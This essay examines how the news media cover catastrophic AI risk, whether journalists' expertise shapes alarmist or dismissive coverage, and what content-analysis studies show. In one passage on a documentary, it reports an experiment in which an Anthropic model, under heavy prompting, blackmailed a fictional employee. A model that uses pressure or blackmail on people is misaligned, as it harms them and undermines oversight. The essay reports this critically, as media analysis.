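# News coverage of catastrophic AI risk, the role of journalists' expertise, and the comparison with climate change and Covid-19

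## What is claimed about journalists, expertise and AI risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Catastrophic risk is a broader term for very large-scale harm, with extinction as the extreme case. News organisations gave these risks little coverage before 2023. They have returned to the subject in waves since then, and people have begun to argue about whether journalists know enough to cover it. Critics with otherwise opposing views on AI agree that the press gets the story wrong. Some say reporters spread baseless panic, and others say they dismiss a real danger. Both camps put much of the blame on what reporters do or don't know.

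### The spring of 2023

Catastrophic AI risk reached the front pages a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, now more than 31,000, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and in the same paragraph whether it should let machines flood its news with propaganda and take its jobs. On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, issued a 22-word statement with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, as pandemics and nuclear war are. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two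 most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that a long menu of proposals would have diluted the message. The remark reappears in a *Q&A* (2023) with John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), a magazine about the press.

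The signatures made the statement news, but they also made it hard to report, because the chief executives could be seen as experts testifying against their own interest or as salesmen telling the public how powerful their product was. A newsroom had to lean towards one reading. Media researchers call this a frame: the angle a story takes, which selects what counts as the problem, its cause and its remedy. The headline of DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) presents the technology as the danger and the people closest to it as raising the alarm. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) covered the same statement on the same day, but its last paragraphs relay a tech writer's doubts about who funded the centre and the columnist Brian Merchant's argument that "apocalyptic doomsaying" serves the marketing strategy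 of someone like OpenAI's Sam Altman. In those paragraphs, the problem is a set of companies seeking a say in their own regulation.

A third frame, immediate harms, was still heavily used three years later. It covers the damage AI already does or could soon do, such as bias, fraud, job loss and surveillance. Lennard (2026) used it in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objecting that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

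### Contested terms

The amount of coverage an issue gets, apart from its angle, affects how important people consider the issue. This effect is called agenda setting. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a checklist based on a reading of more than 50 articles in five publications, relies on this idea when it argues that stories of AI wiping out humanity overshadow present problems such as bias and tools that nobody has properly validated. The claim that attention to existential risk reduces concern about immediate harms is known as the distraction hypothesis, and the checklist states it as a fact without giving any measurement.

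"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, proposed criteria for the label in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published in Techdirt in April 2023. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had asked whether he counted, since he doubted that robots would take over but feared that a glut of misinformation would undermine democracy. Her criteria include making up scenarios in which AI kills everyone, having no evidence for them, and soliciting support as one of the few who can prevent it. By this definition Marcus is not a doomer, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an advocate of shutting advanced AI development down, meets every criterion. Nobody would accept the definition of themselves, because it assumes that the person's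 warnings are unfounded. A reporter who uses the word in her sense has therefore taken a side on whether those warnings are justified.

A specialist reporter covers one subject, or beat, over a long period, while a generalist moves from story to story. Few reporters specialise in AI. *The case for journalism on AI* cites an estimate by Shakeel Hashim of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism that about 20 journalists worldwide cover AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. The center funds such reporting and so has a reason to notice a shortage, but the number would be small even if it were five times higher. Most people who write about AI in a given week therefore also cover other subjects, and they rely on expert sources, who are people quoted for their knowledge of the subject, whether they work in the industry or independently of it. Whether those who work in the industry should count as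 experts is disputed. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

The last term is false balance, which means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. Researchers have studied it most closely in reporting on climate change. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, made this accusation against a documentary that puts the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li alongside Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. It would be much harder to say which side the film had given too much weight if Li were paired with Hinton or Bengio instead. Mecklin told CJR in 2023 that scientists and policy experts differed significantly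 over whether machine superintelligence would ever happen, let alone when. An accusation of false balance assumes that the evidence or expert opinion is known to favour one side, and people who make the accusation about coverage of existential risk disagree about which side that is.

### Reporters who know too little and spread alarm

The first version of the claim is that reporters without technical knowledge repeat alarming stories because they can't see what is wrong with them. Weiss-Blatt gives some good examples. In 2023 the campaigner Tristan Harris kept citing a survey in which half of more than 700 AI researchers supposedly put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or higher. He cited it on NBC and, with two co-authors, in the *New York Times*, and *TIME* printed the same claim from another guest writer. Weiss-Blatt checked the survey's data. The research group AI Impacts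 had contacted people from two machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) had responded. Only 149 answered the question about extinction from AI, and 162 answered a companion question about human failure to control it. Eighty-one people gave a figure of 10% or more.

An editor who knew some statistics would have caught the mistake in the "700" figure, but probably wouldn't have cut the claim, because 81 is exactly half of 162 and "half of those who answered" would still be accurate. The low response rate is a worse problem, and so is the wording, which combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and set no date for either.

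In her second case, an interviewee in the documentary tells the director that a model made by Anthropic learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee. According to Weiss-Blatt, the researchers running the experiment had pressed the model hard and gone through hundreds of prompts before they got that outcome. A reporter who knew this could still run the story, but would describe it as what a model does under engineered pressure, and readers could judge how far that applies to ordinary use.

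Ignorance of machine learning matters less to her overall argument than these cases suggest. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, her fullest treatment of the press, begins with the June 2023 *TIME* cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY". The first explanation she finds for such headlines is traffic. Microsoft's chief technology officer described a New York Times account of an unsettling conversation with the Bing chatbot as one of the most-read stories in the paper's history. A Guardian writer reported that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case counterpart. The journalists she interviewed gave similar reasons. Matthew Hutson of *The New Yorker* said people attend more to threats, and Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that praising a company for good AI holds nobody to account. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica blamed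 a lifetime of films about machines taking over.

None of that is due to ignorance. Kevin Roose, who wrote the Bing story, is a technology columnist, and an editor who knows how a language model works can still choose the headline that people will click on.

In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt argues that the knowledge reporters lack is mostly social. She wants every story about out-of-control AI to say who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work. Her own answer is usually rationalism, a movement that grew up around online forums devoted to better reasoning, and effective altruism, whose followers try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Effective altruist donors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety. Torres (2026), a former insider of ten years, makes a related complaint in *The Media Is Failing Us*, that many journalists appear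 to know little about the worldview of the people they quote. But Torres also names three journalists who do know it, Kelsey Piper, Ezra Klein and Hashim. Knowing it has evidently not made Klein or Hashim dismissive, since Klein has told his readers that human-level AI may be close and Hashim wants newsrooms to plan for it.

If "expertise" means technical knowledge, this version predicts that alarm is strongest among generalists and fades as a reporter spends years on the beat. Of two journalists covering the same experiment, the better-informed one should give more space to the set-up and less to catastrophe. A finding that specialists write about extinction at least as often as generalists do would count heavily against this prediction. So would a finding that alarm follows readership figures regardless of who wrote the article, because the incentive to attract readers would then explain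 the coverage without any appeal to ignorance. Many of the most alarming items in Weiss-Blatt's own collection also fit the theory badly. The *TIME* article in which Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes on rogue data centres, and the New York Times essay by Harris and his co-authors, were opinion pieces from outside contributors. They are evidence of what editors chose to print, not of whether reporters misunderstood anything.

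### Reporters who know too little and wave the danger away

In *The media reckons with AGI*, an essay for the journalism site Nieman Lab's predictions for 2025, Hashim, by contrast, fears that journalists will repeat the mistake they made with climate change. This time the subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. The NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that man-made climate change was real, imminent and potentially catastrophic. Hashim argues that journalists then spent decades on "both-sidesism" when they should have conveyed the scientific consensus, and that the public and policymakers took the problem less seriously as a result. He writes that if you mention AGI to most journalists, "you'll get an eyeroll and a scoff", and that they take it for a marketing stunt or science fiction.

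Hashim argues against scoffing because the people building the technology mean what they say. He cites Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who told the Senate that AGI was "an entirely serious goal" for the companies. Many staff expected to reach it within two years. Even Yann LeCun of Meta, a long-standing sceptic, had come to think it was a decade or two away, and Hashim adds that independent scientists such as Bengio and Hinton agreed the prospect was serious. He wanted newsrooms to stop framing talk of AGI as marketing, expand their coverage, and ask what police forces, armies and governments would do with such systems.

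Sincerity answers the charge of cynical marketing, but it doesn't show that a prediction is accurate. Hashim partly concedes this when he notes that people have wrongly thought AGI imminent before. His argument for accuracy rests on the pace of progress, particularly on systems that by late 2024 already beat people at a variety of PhD-level tasks. That is a better argument, and a reporter needs technical knowledge to assess it. The essay is also mainly about AGI arriving, and it treats catastrophe as one consequence that many experts fear. A journalist could therefore accept everything Hashim says about timing and still doubt that AGI will kill anybody.

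The Hansen comparison has its own trouble. Hansen worked for a government agency and had no climate to sell, whereas several of the people who signed the 2023 statement run the companies in question. That doesn't make them wrong. It does make a reporter's suspicion more reasonable than it was in 1988, and Hashim treats the suspicion as mere laziness. (Climate is only one of the available analogies. Hendrycks reached for the world's unreadiness before Covid-19, as the entrepreneur Matt Shumer would do later.)

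"Expertise" in this version of the theory means partly technical knowledge and partly having talked to insiders, which usually go together but don't have to. If the theory is right, the marketing frame should be most common among the reporters who know least, and become rarer as they learn more. Many well-informed journalists who dismiss the warnings would be evidence against it, and some are easy to find. Merchant was the Los Angeles Times's technology columnist when he wrote its line about doomsaying as strategy. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) calls the September 2026 coverage "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish" but accepts that rushed adoption of AI could have fatal outcomes at scale. That position may be mistaken, but it doesn't seem to come from unfamiliarity with the subject.

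### One cause with two opposite effects

Weiss-Blatt's account implies that reporters would become less alarmed if they learned more, while Hashim's implies that they would become more alarmed. If a lack of expertise can explain both frightening and dismissive stories, it is compatible with any coverage. It therefore explains nothing unless the person citing it specifies whether it makes coverage more alarming or more dismissive, and under what conditions.

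The theory can be tested only if expertise is measured by something other than opinion, such as years on the beat, scientific training, or a test of whether the reporter can correctly describe how an experiment worked. If each side treats its own conclusion as the mark of knowledge, so that an informed journalist is one who sees through the panic or one who has grasped what is coming, then anyone who breaks the pattern can be dismissed as not an expert. It also helps to ask whether coverage differs between reporters who know more and reporters who know less, rather than whether it is too alarmed, which presupposes an answer about how dangerous AI is.

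*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* says bluntly that most journalists "aren't sufficiently familiar with the technology". In its examples, the resulting coverage promotes AI rather than panicking about it or scoffing at it. A December 2019 New York Times feature on Bakpax, an educational tool, relied almost wholly on company spokespeople and borrowed freely from the firm's publicity. The checklist counts 19 faults in the article. Bakpax shut down in May 2022. A September 2019 CNN report led with the success of AI diagnosis, although fewer than 1% of the papers behind the underlying study had followed robust reporting practices.

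Those stories all depend on their sources. A reporter who can't check a claim repeats what the source says, which might be a sales pitch one year and a warning of extinction another. On this reading, ignorance can push coverage towards either boosterism or dread, depending on the source, so generalists' stories should swing between the two more than specialists' stories do. This explanation is testable, and it can account for Weiss-Blatt's examples and some of Hashim's. It accounts less well for the scoffers, who refuse to repeat what the companies tell them. Defending it there would require evidence that they took their view from other sources, such as academic critics or other journalists.

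### Reporters who know the field and take on its assumptions

Dependence may deepen with experience. In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein said that "person after person" from AI laboratories and government had been coming to him to say that they expected AGI in two or three years. Roose wrote in the same newspaper soon afterwards that the change was bigger than most people understood. The technology journalist Casey Newton had already warned that sceptics downplayed AI at their own risk. These are among the best-connected people writing about AI, and their connections worry the critic Max Read, the subject of CJR's *Q&A* (2025).

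Read rejects Hashim's picture of journalists as scoffers. He says the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest newspapers are "unquestionably non-skeptics" and that the Times has been a huge driver of the latest cycle of hype. If Roose feels surrounded by doubters, that may be because every post he writes about AI draws replies calling it a scam. Read accepts that people in the industry talk about AGI, but he thinks journalists should keep some distance from the industry and should not borrow a framework that has no agreed definition or measurable threshold and that helps companies raise money. OpenAI had an unusually direct stake at the time, because its contract with Microsoft allowed it to end the partnership once its board declared that AGI had arrived. Read tells CJR that a journalist can drop the term without pretending that the technology doesn't work.

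Others have found a similar closeness lower in the hierarchy. Nielsen (2024), in *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine*, concludes that industry sources tend to lead the coverage, which often takes their claims about what AI can do now and will do in the future at face value. Bode also complains of journalists' ignorance, arguing that the industry persuaded a credulous press to accept its doomsday story.

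Here, "expertise" means access, the contacts and background conversations that a reporter accumulates over years, and it distorts coverage rather than correcting it as technical knowledge was supposed to. On this argument, the reporters with the most company sources should be the first to adopt company vocabulary and timetables. Tone is a poor guide to whether they have, because the companies make both thrilling and frightening claims about their products. Read was talking about AGI and did not discuss extinction. His argument extends to extinction coverage only if danger is part of the framework reporters absorb. Given who signed the 2023 statement, that seems fair to me, at least as a working assumption about the laboratories' leaders.

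Capture and learning look alike from outside. If a columnist spends two years talking to people who build AI and ends up believing them, they may have worn down his judgement or shown him good evidence. The forecast from Klein's sources can't settle the question yet, because two to three years from March 2025 means March 2027 at the earliest. In the meantime, the best test is to compare reporters who rely on company contacts with those who rely on academics, documents and their own trials of the software. If both groups come to expect AGI equally soon, access doesn't explain the belief. Reporters who have long access and stay hostile would also count against the theory. Karen Hao, who covered AI for the Wall Street Journal and *The Atlantic* and wrote *Empire of AI*, a highly critical book about OpenAI, may be an example. A single counterexample doesn't refute a tendency, though, and Read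 himself insists that journalists' reactions are far from uniform.

Other pressures work in the opposite direction, which makes the prediction harder to interpret. Writers have reason to resent a product whose makers sometimes say cheerfully that it will put them out of work. Read points out in CJR that journalists with twenty years in the trade have lived through two earlier rounds of technology money that left the business worse off. Long experience in journalism may therefore make reporters more suspicious, and long experience on the AI beat may make them more accepting. A study that counts only "years of experience" would mix the two effects.

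### Reporters whom a programme has trained or chosen

The fourth version places the cause earlier, when a reporter enters the field. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes the claim most strongly, saying that donors sceptical of AI pay to place reporters in major newsrooms through the Tarbell fellowship, and that the reporters then amplify the donors' concerns. Tarbell says that it chooses fellows for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, and that it is not involved in what they write. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that Tarbell's funding had become openly disputed.

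This accusation could refer to two different mechanisms. A programme might make reporters worried by teaching them to see AI as dangerous, or it might attract reporters who are already worried, which would be a selection effect. Tarbell's own recruitment notice makes the second mechanism easy to believe. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* describes the ideal applicant as someone who wants a career in journalism and is already "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". The notice appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where such people are easy to find. A background in technical research or AI governance is welcome but not required. "Expertise" here means a credential that may come with a point of view, and an outsider can't tell from the credential how much of that view the applicant already held.

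If training changes how fellows report, their articles should differ in subject and tone between the year before the programme and the year after. If the programme selects reporters who are already interested in the subject, their articles should look much the same before and after, but differ from those of colleagues who never applied. Rejected applicants would make the best comparison group, since they share the interest but did not receive the training. If fellows write about existential risk no more often than other reporters on the same beat at the same outlet, neither explanation holds, and the editors who commission the work are more likely than the donors to explain the coverage.

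The same logic applies to specialists who never held a fellowship. People who think AI will change everything have more reason to ask for the AI beat, and to stay on it, than people who think it is a passing trend. If a count of articles showed that specialists write about extinction more than generalists do, that would be evidence against the first version but consistent with the other three. Hashim could say the specialists' concern came from what they had learned, Read that it came from their sources, and a critic of the fellowships that they already had it when they arrived. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing whom each reporter quoted and what that reporter had written before taking the job.

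## How often the news presents AI as a catastrophic threat

All four versions of the claim are explanations for a supposed habit of the press, either spreading fear or dismissing the danger, so the first step is to check how common that habit is. Researchers do this through content analysis, in which they code the content of a sample of articles by fixed rules, now often with a language model doing most of the reading. In the most useful count so far, extinction or loss of control comes up in about 7% of the articles that mention some harm from AI, and in about 3% of all articles about AI.

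That count stops in October 2024, and later publications haven't updated it. Even *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) covers articles only up to September 2024, so none of these figures include the wave of extinction stories in September 2026.

### Seven per cent or three

The count comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a worldwide news database for 41 terms such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", and kept articles from national news sites that had a rating for political bias. Paywalls and dead links prevented them from downloading about three quarters of the articles. They ended up with 42,853 articles in English, from 168 sites in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 43% of the articles came from the United States.

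OpenAI's GPT-4o first judged whether each article described any effect of AI, good or bad. It then summarized each negative effect in one sentence, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. The researchers started with a list of risks that others had compiled from government and company policies, which had no entry for human extinction. They added "existential risks" and 15 other categories.

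The middle column below gives their results for the six categories that GPT-4o could recognise reliably enough. The right-hand column shows the same articles as a share of the whole sample. An article can count in several rows.

| Type of risk | Share of articles that mention a harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% | 12.5% |
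| Cognitive (mental health, over-reliance) | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety (abuse material, hate speech) | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Both percentages in the existential row refer to the same 1,180 or so articles that mention extinction or loss of control. These make up 7% of articles about what AI might do wrong and 3% of all articles about AI. Depending on which figure is chosen, the same coverage can be used to support the view that the press is obsessed with doom or that it neglects the danger. The researchers also sorted 1,060 individual harms by hand, of which 38 (3.6%) were existential.

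"All AI articles" is a loose category. The 41 search terms included "driverless car", "virtual reality" and "weapons system", which can bring in articles, such as headset reviews, that nobody would expect to discuss human extinction. Piper and Pearman searched twelve newspapers for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 48,201 articles, but only 8,924 were about AI. Some of the others were about Air India. A researcher who didn't remove the irrelevant articles could make almost any theme look five times rarer than it is.

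Immediate harms get far more coverage than existential risk, whichever denominator is used. Economic harms such as job losses appeared in 25.3% of the articles that mentioned a harm, three and a half times the share for existential risk. Privacy (13.6%) and discrimination (13.0%) each came up nearly twice as often as existential risk. These figures count against the distraction hypothesis, at least the version that says apocalyptic stories have pushed bias and fraud out of the news. Apocalyptic stories may still have been placed more prominently, which a count of articles can't measure. There is more support for Lennard's complaint that talk of apocalypse leaves out data centres, because environmental harm appeared about a quarter as often as existential risk.

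Allaham and colleagues didn't code benefits separately, but their totals allow an estimate. GPT-4o found some effect of AI in 32,439 articles and a negative effect in 16,312. The other 16,127 articles, 38% of the whole sample, are presumably mostly stories in which AI does something useful and nothing bad. They outnumber the articles that raised existential risk by more than 13 to 1. The real figure for benefits must be higher, since this estimate leaves out articles that mention both a benefit and a harm.

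The 7% figure may be slightly too high. In the hand-sorted sample, GPT-4o correctly identified 36 of the 38 existential items but also put 12 others in that category. If it made the same mistakes everywhere, the true figure would be closer to 6%. The prompt also mistakenly defined "existential threats" in terms of unequal access to AI, apparently because the text was pasted from the entry on ethics. GPT-4o seems to have followed the label and ignored the definition, since it could hardly have found 36 of the 38 items otherwise. All the harm categories are probably somewhat inflated, because 97 of the 1,060 summaries described no real harm and GPT-4o recognised only about 5% of those as empty.

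### What counts as existential

The existential category includes extinction ("demising of the human race"), loss of control that ends in war or the use of nuclear weapons, and AI systems that work against human interests. The researchers give no separate figure for extinction, but it must be below 7%.

Six months later, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied different categories to a similar collection of articles from the same period. The collection covered only six countries (the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa), and 12,385 of its 31,252 articles mentioned a harm. The categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier taxonomies into seven domains. None of the seven domains is about extinction. The closest, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", appeared in 19% of the articles that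 mentioned a harm, ranging from 14% in Australia to 21% in Israel.

That 19% of coverage includes more than stories about AI escaping control. The domain covers AI that pursues its own goals and AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm, but also software that fails in ordinary use, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and the question of whether AI has rights. Some catastrophic risks fall under other domains. A story about a terrorist building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help would come under "malicious actors & misuse", which appeared in a third of the articles but also covers scams, deepfakes and cheating on essays. Neither paper gives a figure for catastrophic risk in the broad sense, because both spread it across categories in which most of the stories are about something else.

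Newspapers' own vocabulary may blur catastrophic AI risk with military uses of AI. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, together with 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They took only the text within two sentences of an AI-related term and used a program to group words that appear in similar contexts. One Twitter group, which they labelled existential risk, consisted of "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". The closest newspaper group included "doomsday", "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons". The researchers labelled it "X-risk Campaigns", but the words fit the campaign against killer robots at least as well, and that campaign predates ChatGPT and mainly concerns military uses of AI. The groups don't measure the share of articles on each theme,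 but they do suggest that a keyword search for doom in newspapers will also return many articles about arms control.

### Countries and politics

National differences in coverage of existential risk are modest. In the 27-country sample, existential risk appeared in 9.0% of articles about AI harms in Europe and in the Middle East (here Israel and Turkey) and 6.7% in North America, with the lowest share in Africa. The sample consists of free English-language sites, so "Europe" mostly means Britain and Ireland, and coverage in *Le Monde* or *Bild* may have been quite different.

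Tone varies between regions much more than subject does. Piper and Pearman studied 8,924 articles from twelve English-language newspapers in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to state the moral of each article, as if it were a fable, and to reduce that moral to a few keywords. The morals of North American articles leaned towards scepticism, risk, greed and exploitation, while those from elsewhere leaned towards progress, prosperity and cooperation. They estimated that an AI article had a 33% chance of being negative in the North American papers, compared with 13% to 15% in the other three regions.

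The negative tone of the four North American papers (the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Globe and Mail*) wasn't particular to AI. They were negative in 41% of the articles that weren't mainly about AI, a slightly higher share than in those that were. North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for the negative tone.

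Two things weaken the result. The cautionary keywords are words like "fairness", "privacy" and "trust", so a cautionary article may have nothing to do with catastrophe. And in their published prompts for judging tone, the researchers ask how AI comes across in the story, which is an odd question about an article that barely mentions AI and makes the 41% less reliable than the 33%. Even so, the result is a reason to check how a newspaper writes about housing or the weather before blaming its reporter's alarm about AI on ignorance of machine learning.

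In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of harm articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. The outlets' political leanings came from ratings by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The figure for right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand was 23.1%, but it deserves little weight because Allaham and colleagues say that such outlets were barely represented in that part of the sample. Three articles out of 13 would give the same percentage.

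Their six-country paper looks more closely at American outlets. Right-leaning sites were the most likely to report malicious use of AI (43.1% of their harm articles, against 36.2% on the left) and discrimination (36.1% against 24.9%). The discrimination figures do not show that the right worried more than the left about the same problem, because the two sides reported different kinds of discrimination. Left-leaning sites covered the arrest of a pregnant woman whom facial recognition had misidentified, and mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. Right-leaning sites covered Google's Gemini drawing the American founding fathers as people of colour, and chatbots that disfavour conservatives.

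The choice of taxonomy can reverse a result. Right-leaning American sites wrote the least about "socioeconomic & environmental" harms in the six-country paper, at 25.7%, but right-leaning North American sites wrote the most about "societal" risks in the 27-country paper, at 58.8%. The two samples differ somewhat, but the more likely reason is that the "societal" category includes deception and political manipulation, which count as malicious use in the MIT scheme.

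The pattern is similar in the MIT domain for safety and failures, where Allaham and colleagues report that left-leaning outlets wrote about weak guardrails and a chatbot without "a real moral compass", while right-leaning ones wrote about the annihilation of humankind and loss of control over civilisation. This agrees with the 9.1% and 6.8%, although they give examples rather than a count. The right-leaning group is also small and unusual, with under 6% of the American articles, more than half of them from two conservative commentary sites, Hot Air and NewsBusters. Still, if an outlet's politics affects how much it writes about extinction, then specialist and generalist reporters have to be compared within the same outlet, or at least between outlets of the same leaning.

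### The months around ChatGPT

Two studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, but they cover the period when catastrophic risk entered ordinary news. Both compare the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. Their samples end on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so they include the argument over the pause letter but almost none of the coverage that the statement prompted.

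Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. They studied semantic frames, a concept from linguistics that differs from "frames" in media research. A semantic frame is the typical situation that a word brings to mind. The verb "warn", for example, brings to mind a speaker, a message and a listener who should heed it. A program marked the frames in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the researchers selected the frames related to danger.

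After the launch, the average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842, and the share with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The "warning" frame became three times as common. Danger frames also appear in sentences where AI isn't the danger, such as one about software that detects fraud, so two people read 400 of the sentences, half from each period, to identify the source of the danger. It was AI in about a third of the sentences from before the launch (35% by one reader's count, 31% by the other's) and about two thirds of those from after it (64% and 67.5%).

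Much of that increase came from specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams. The rest came from sentences that described a threat only vaguely, which rose from roughly 15% of the sample to nearly 30%. Some of these may be about extinction, but many mention only "the risks of AI". Readers learn from such reporting that AI is dangerous but not in what way, so neither believers in catastrophe nor sceptics have much reason to be pleased with it.

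In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) studied only headlines, 1,682 in total, from one national and one regional newspaper in each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. They built an index of "AI anxiety" from nine features of a headline. A headline scores higher if it presents AI as acting, uses a verb normally applied to people, refers to the future or to uncertainty, or names a danger such as a machine uprising. After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by 10.6% overall, rising by 61.4% in the regional papers and falling by 6.8% in the national ones.

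They argue that newspapers that had followed AI for years stayed calm, while those that suddenly had to fill pages with it became alarmed. The *San Francisco Chronicle*, the *Manchester Evening News* and the *Münchner Merkur* expanded their AI coverage 10- to 38-fold, and the index rose at all three. At the *Guardian*, *Le Monde* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, coverage grew less and the index fell. This is close to what the first version of the claim predicts, since alarm was strongest at the newspapers with the least experience of covering AI.

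The evidence for it is weak, however. The *New York Times* and the *San Francisco Chronicle* both expanded their coverage by a factor of about 10.7, but the index fell at the *Times* and rose by half at the *Chronicle*. It rose by 59% at *La Voz de Galicia*, the Spanish regional paper with the steadiest coverage of all, although from a very low level. The *Guardian* and the *New York Times*, which had the most AI headlines of the ten papers, had higher anxiety scores over the whole year than any other paper except the *Manchester Evening News*. Sanguinetti and Palomo also inferred expertise from how much a paper had published before, rather than measuring it directly.

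The index also doesn't measure anxiety well. A headline scores higher for using pronouns and easy words and for leaving out the names of people and places. Headlines written to attract clicks often do these things, and "Will this chatbot do your homework?" does several of them. The nine features aren't very consistent with one another either. Their reliability coefficient is 0.59, and researchers usually hope for at least 0.7.

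A third study of those years did no counting. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises an article by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. All three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, but Magalhães and Smit don't conclude that they were alarmist or systematically hyped the technology. They repeatedly found the idea that AI is coming whatever anyone does, and that only its direction is undecided. Magalhães thinks this idea served the big technology companies, because it left little room for people who would refuse the technology outright. If he is right, frightening and promotional stories can both assume that AI is inevitable, and sorting articles into positive and negative will miss this.

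### Why some researchers find optimism and others alarm

For years, most studies found that news coverage of AI was positive overall. Ryazanov and colleagues list six such studies and only a few exceptions. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite three more and connect the positive tone to the influence of company sources, which fits Nielsen's conclusion that reporters often take industry claims at face value. Sanguinetti and Palomo also cite a 2023 Latin American index in which 42% of digital news about AI was optimistic and 13% pessimistic. Differences in what each study measured explain most of the apparent conflict between these findings and *TIME*'s cover on the end of humanity, or the complaints about panic that followed.

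Much of the difference between studies comes from the periods they cover. Most of the favourable findings are based on articles published before November 2022, when AI was mainly a business and health story. Recent worry has little effect on the average in a sample that spans decades, whereas a sample that begins in 2022 includes hardly any of the quieter years.

The studies also sampled different outlets. Many of the older ones relied on the *New York Times*. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded it because of its paywall and included tabloids. Allaham and colleagues unintentionally lost most paywalled articles, and their American articles about AI harms come disproportionately from the business press, with *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider* supplying almost a quarter. Business publications have their own reasons to focus on jobs and markets, so economic harms may dominate partly because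 of which outlets were sampled.

The results also depend on how much of each article researchers read. Sanguinetti and Palomo found that positive headlines outnumbered negative ones even after ChatGPT's release. Ryazanov and colleagues, who read the full text, found language of danger in 45% of articles from the same months, and both samples include the *Guardian*. The two results are compatible because a headline can announce a new product while the tenth paragraph quotes a professor who is worried about it. People who read only the headlines get a more positive picture, unless the publication uses the threat to promote the story, as *TIME* did.

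The most important distinction for a dispute about alarmism is between mentioning a warning and endorsing it. Allaham and colleagues told GPT-4o to summarise every negative effect in an article, but didn't ask what the writer thought of it. A report that spends five paragraphs treating Hinton's warning with respect counts as one existential article, and in all likelihood so does a column that mentions the warning only to mock it. The Los Angeles Times story of May 2023, which reported the extinction statement and then Brian Merchant's view that such talk is marketing, would count too. The 7% therefore includes both the panic that Weiss-Blatt objects to and the scoffing that Hashim objects to, in unknown proportions. Neither can exceed 7% of the articles that mention a harm, unless scoffing also covers reporters who think so little of the idea that they leave it out.

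### What a count of articles leaves open

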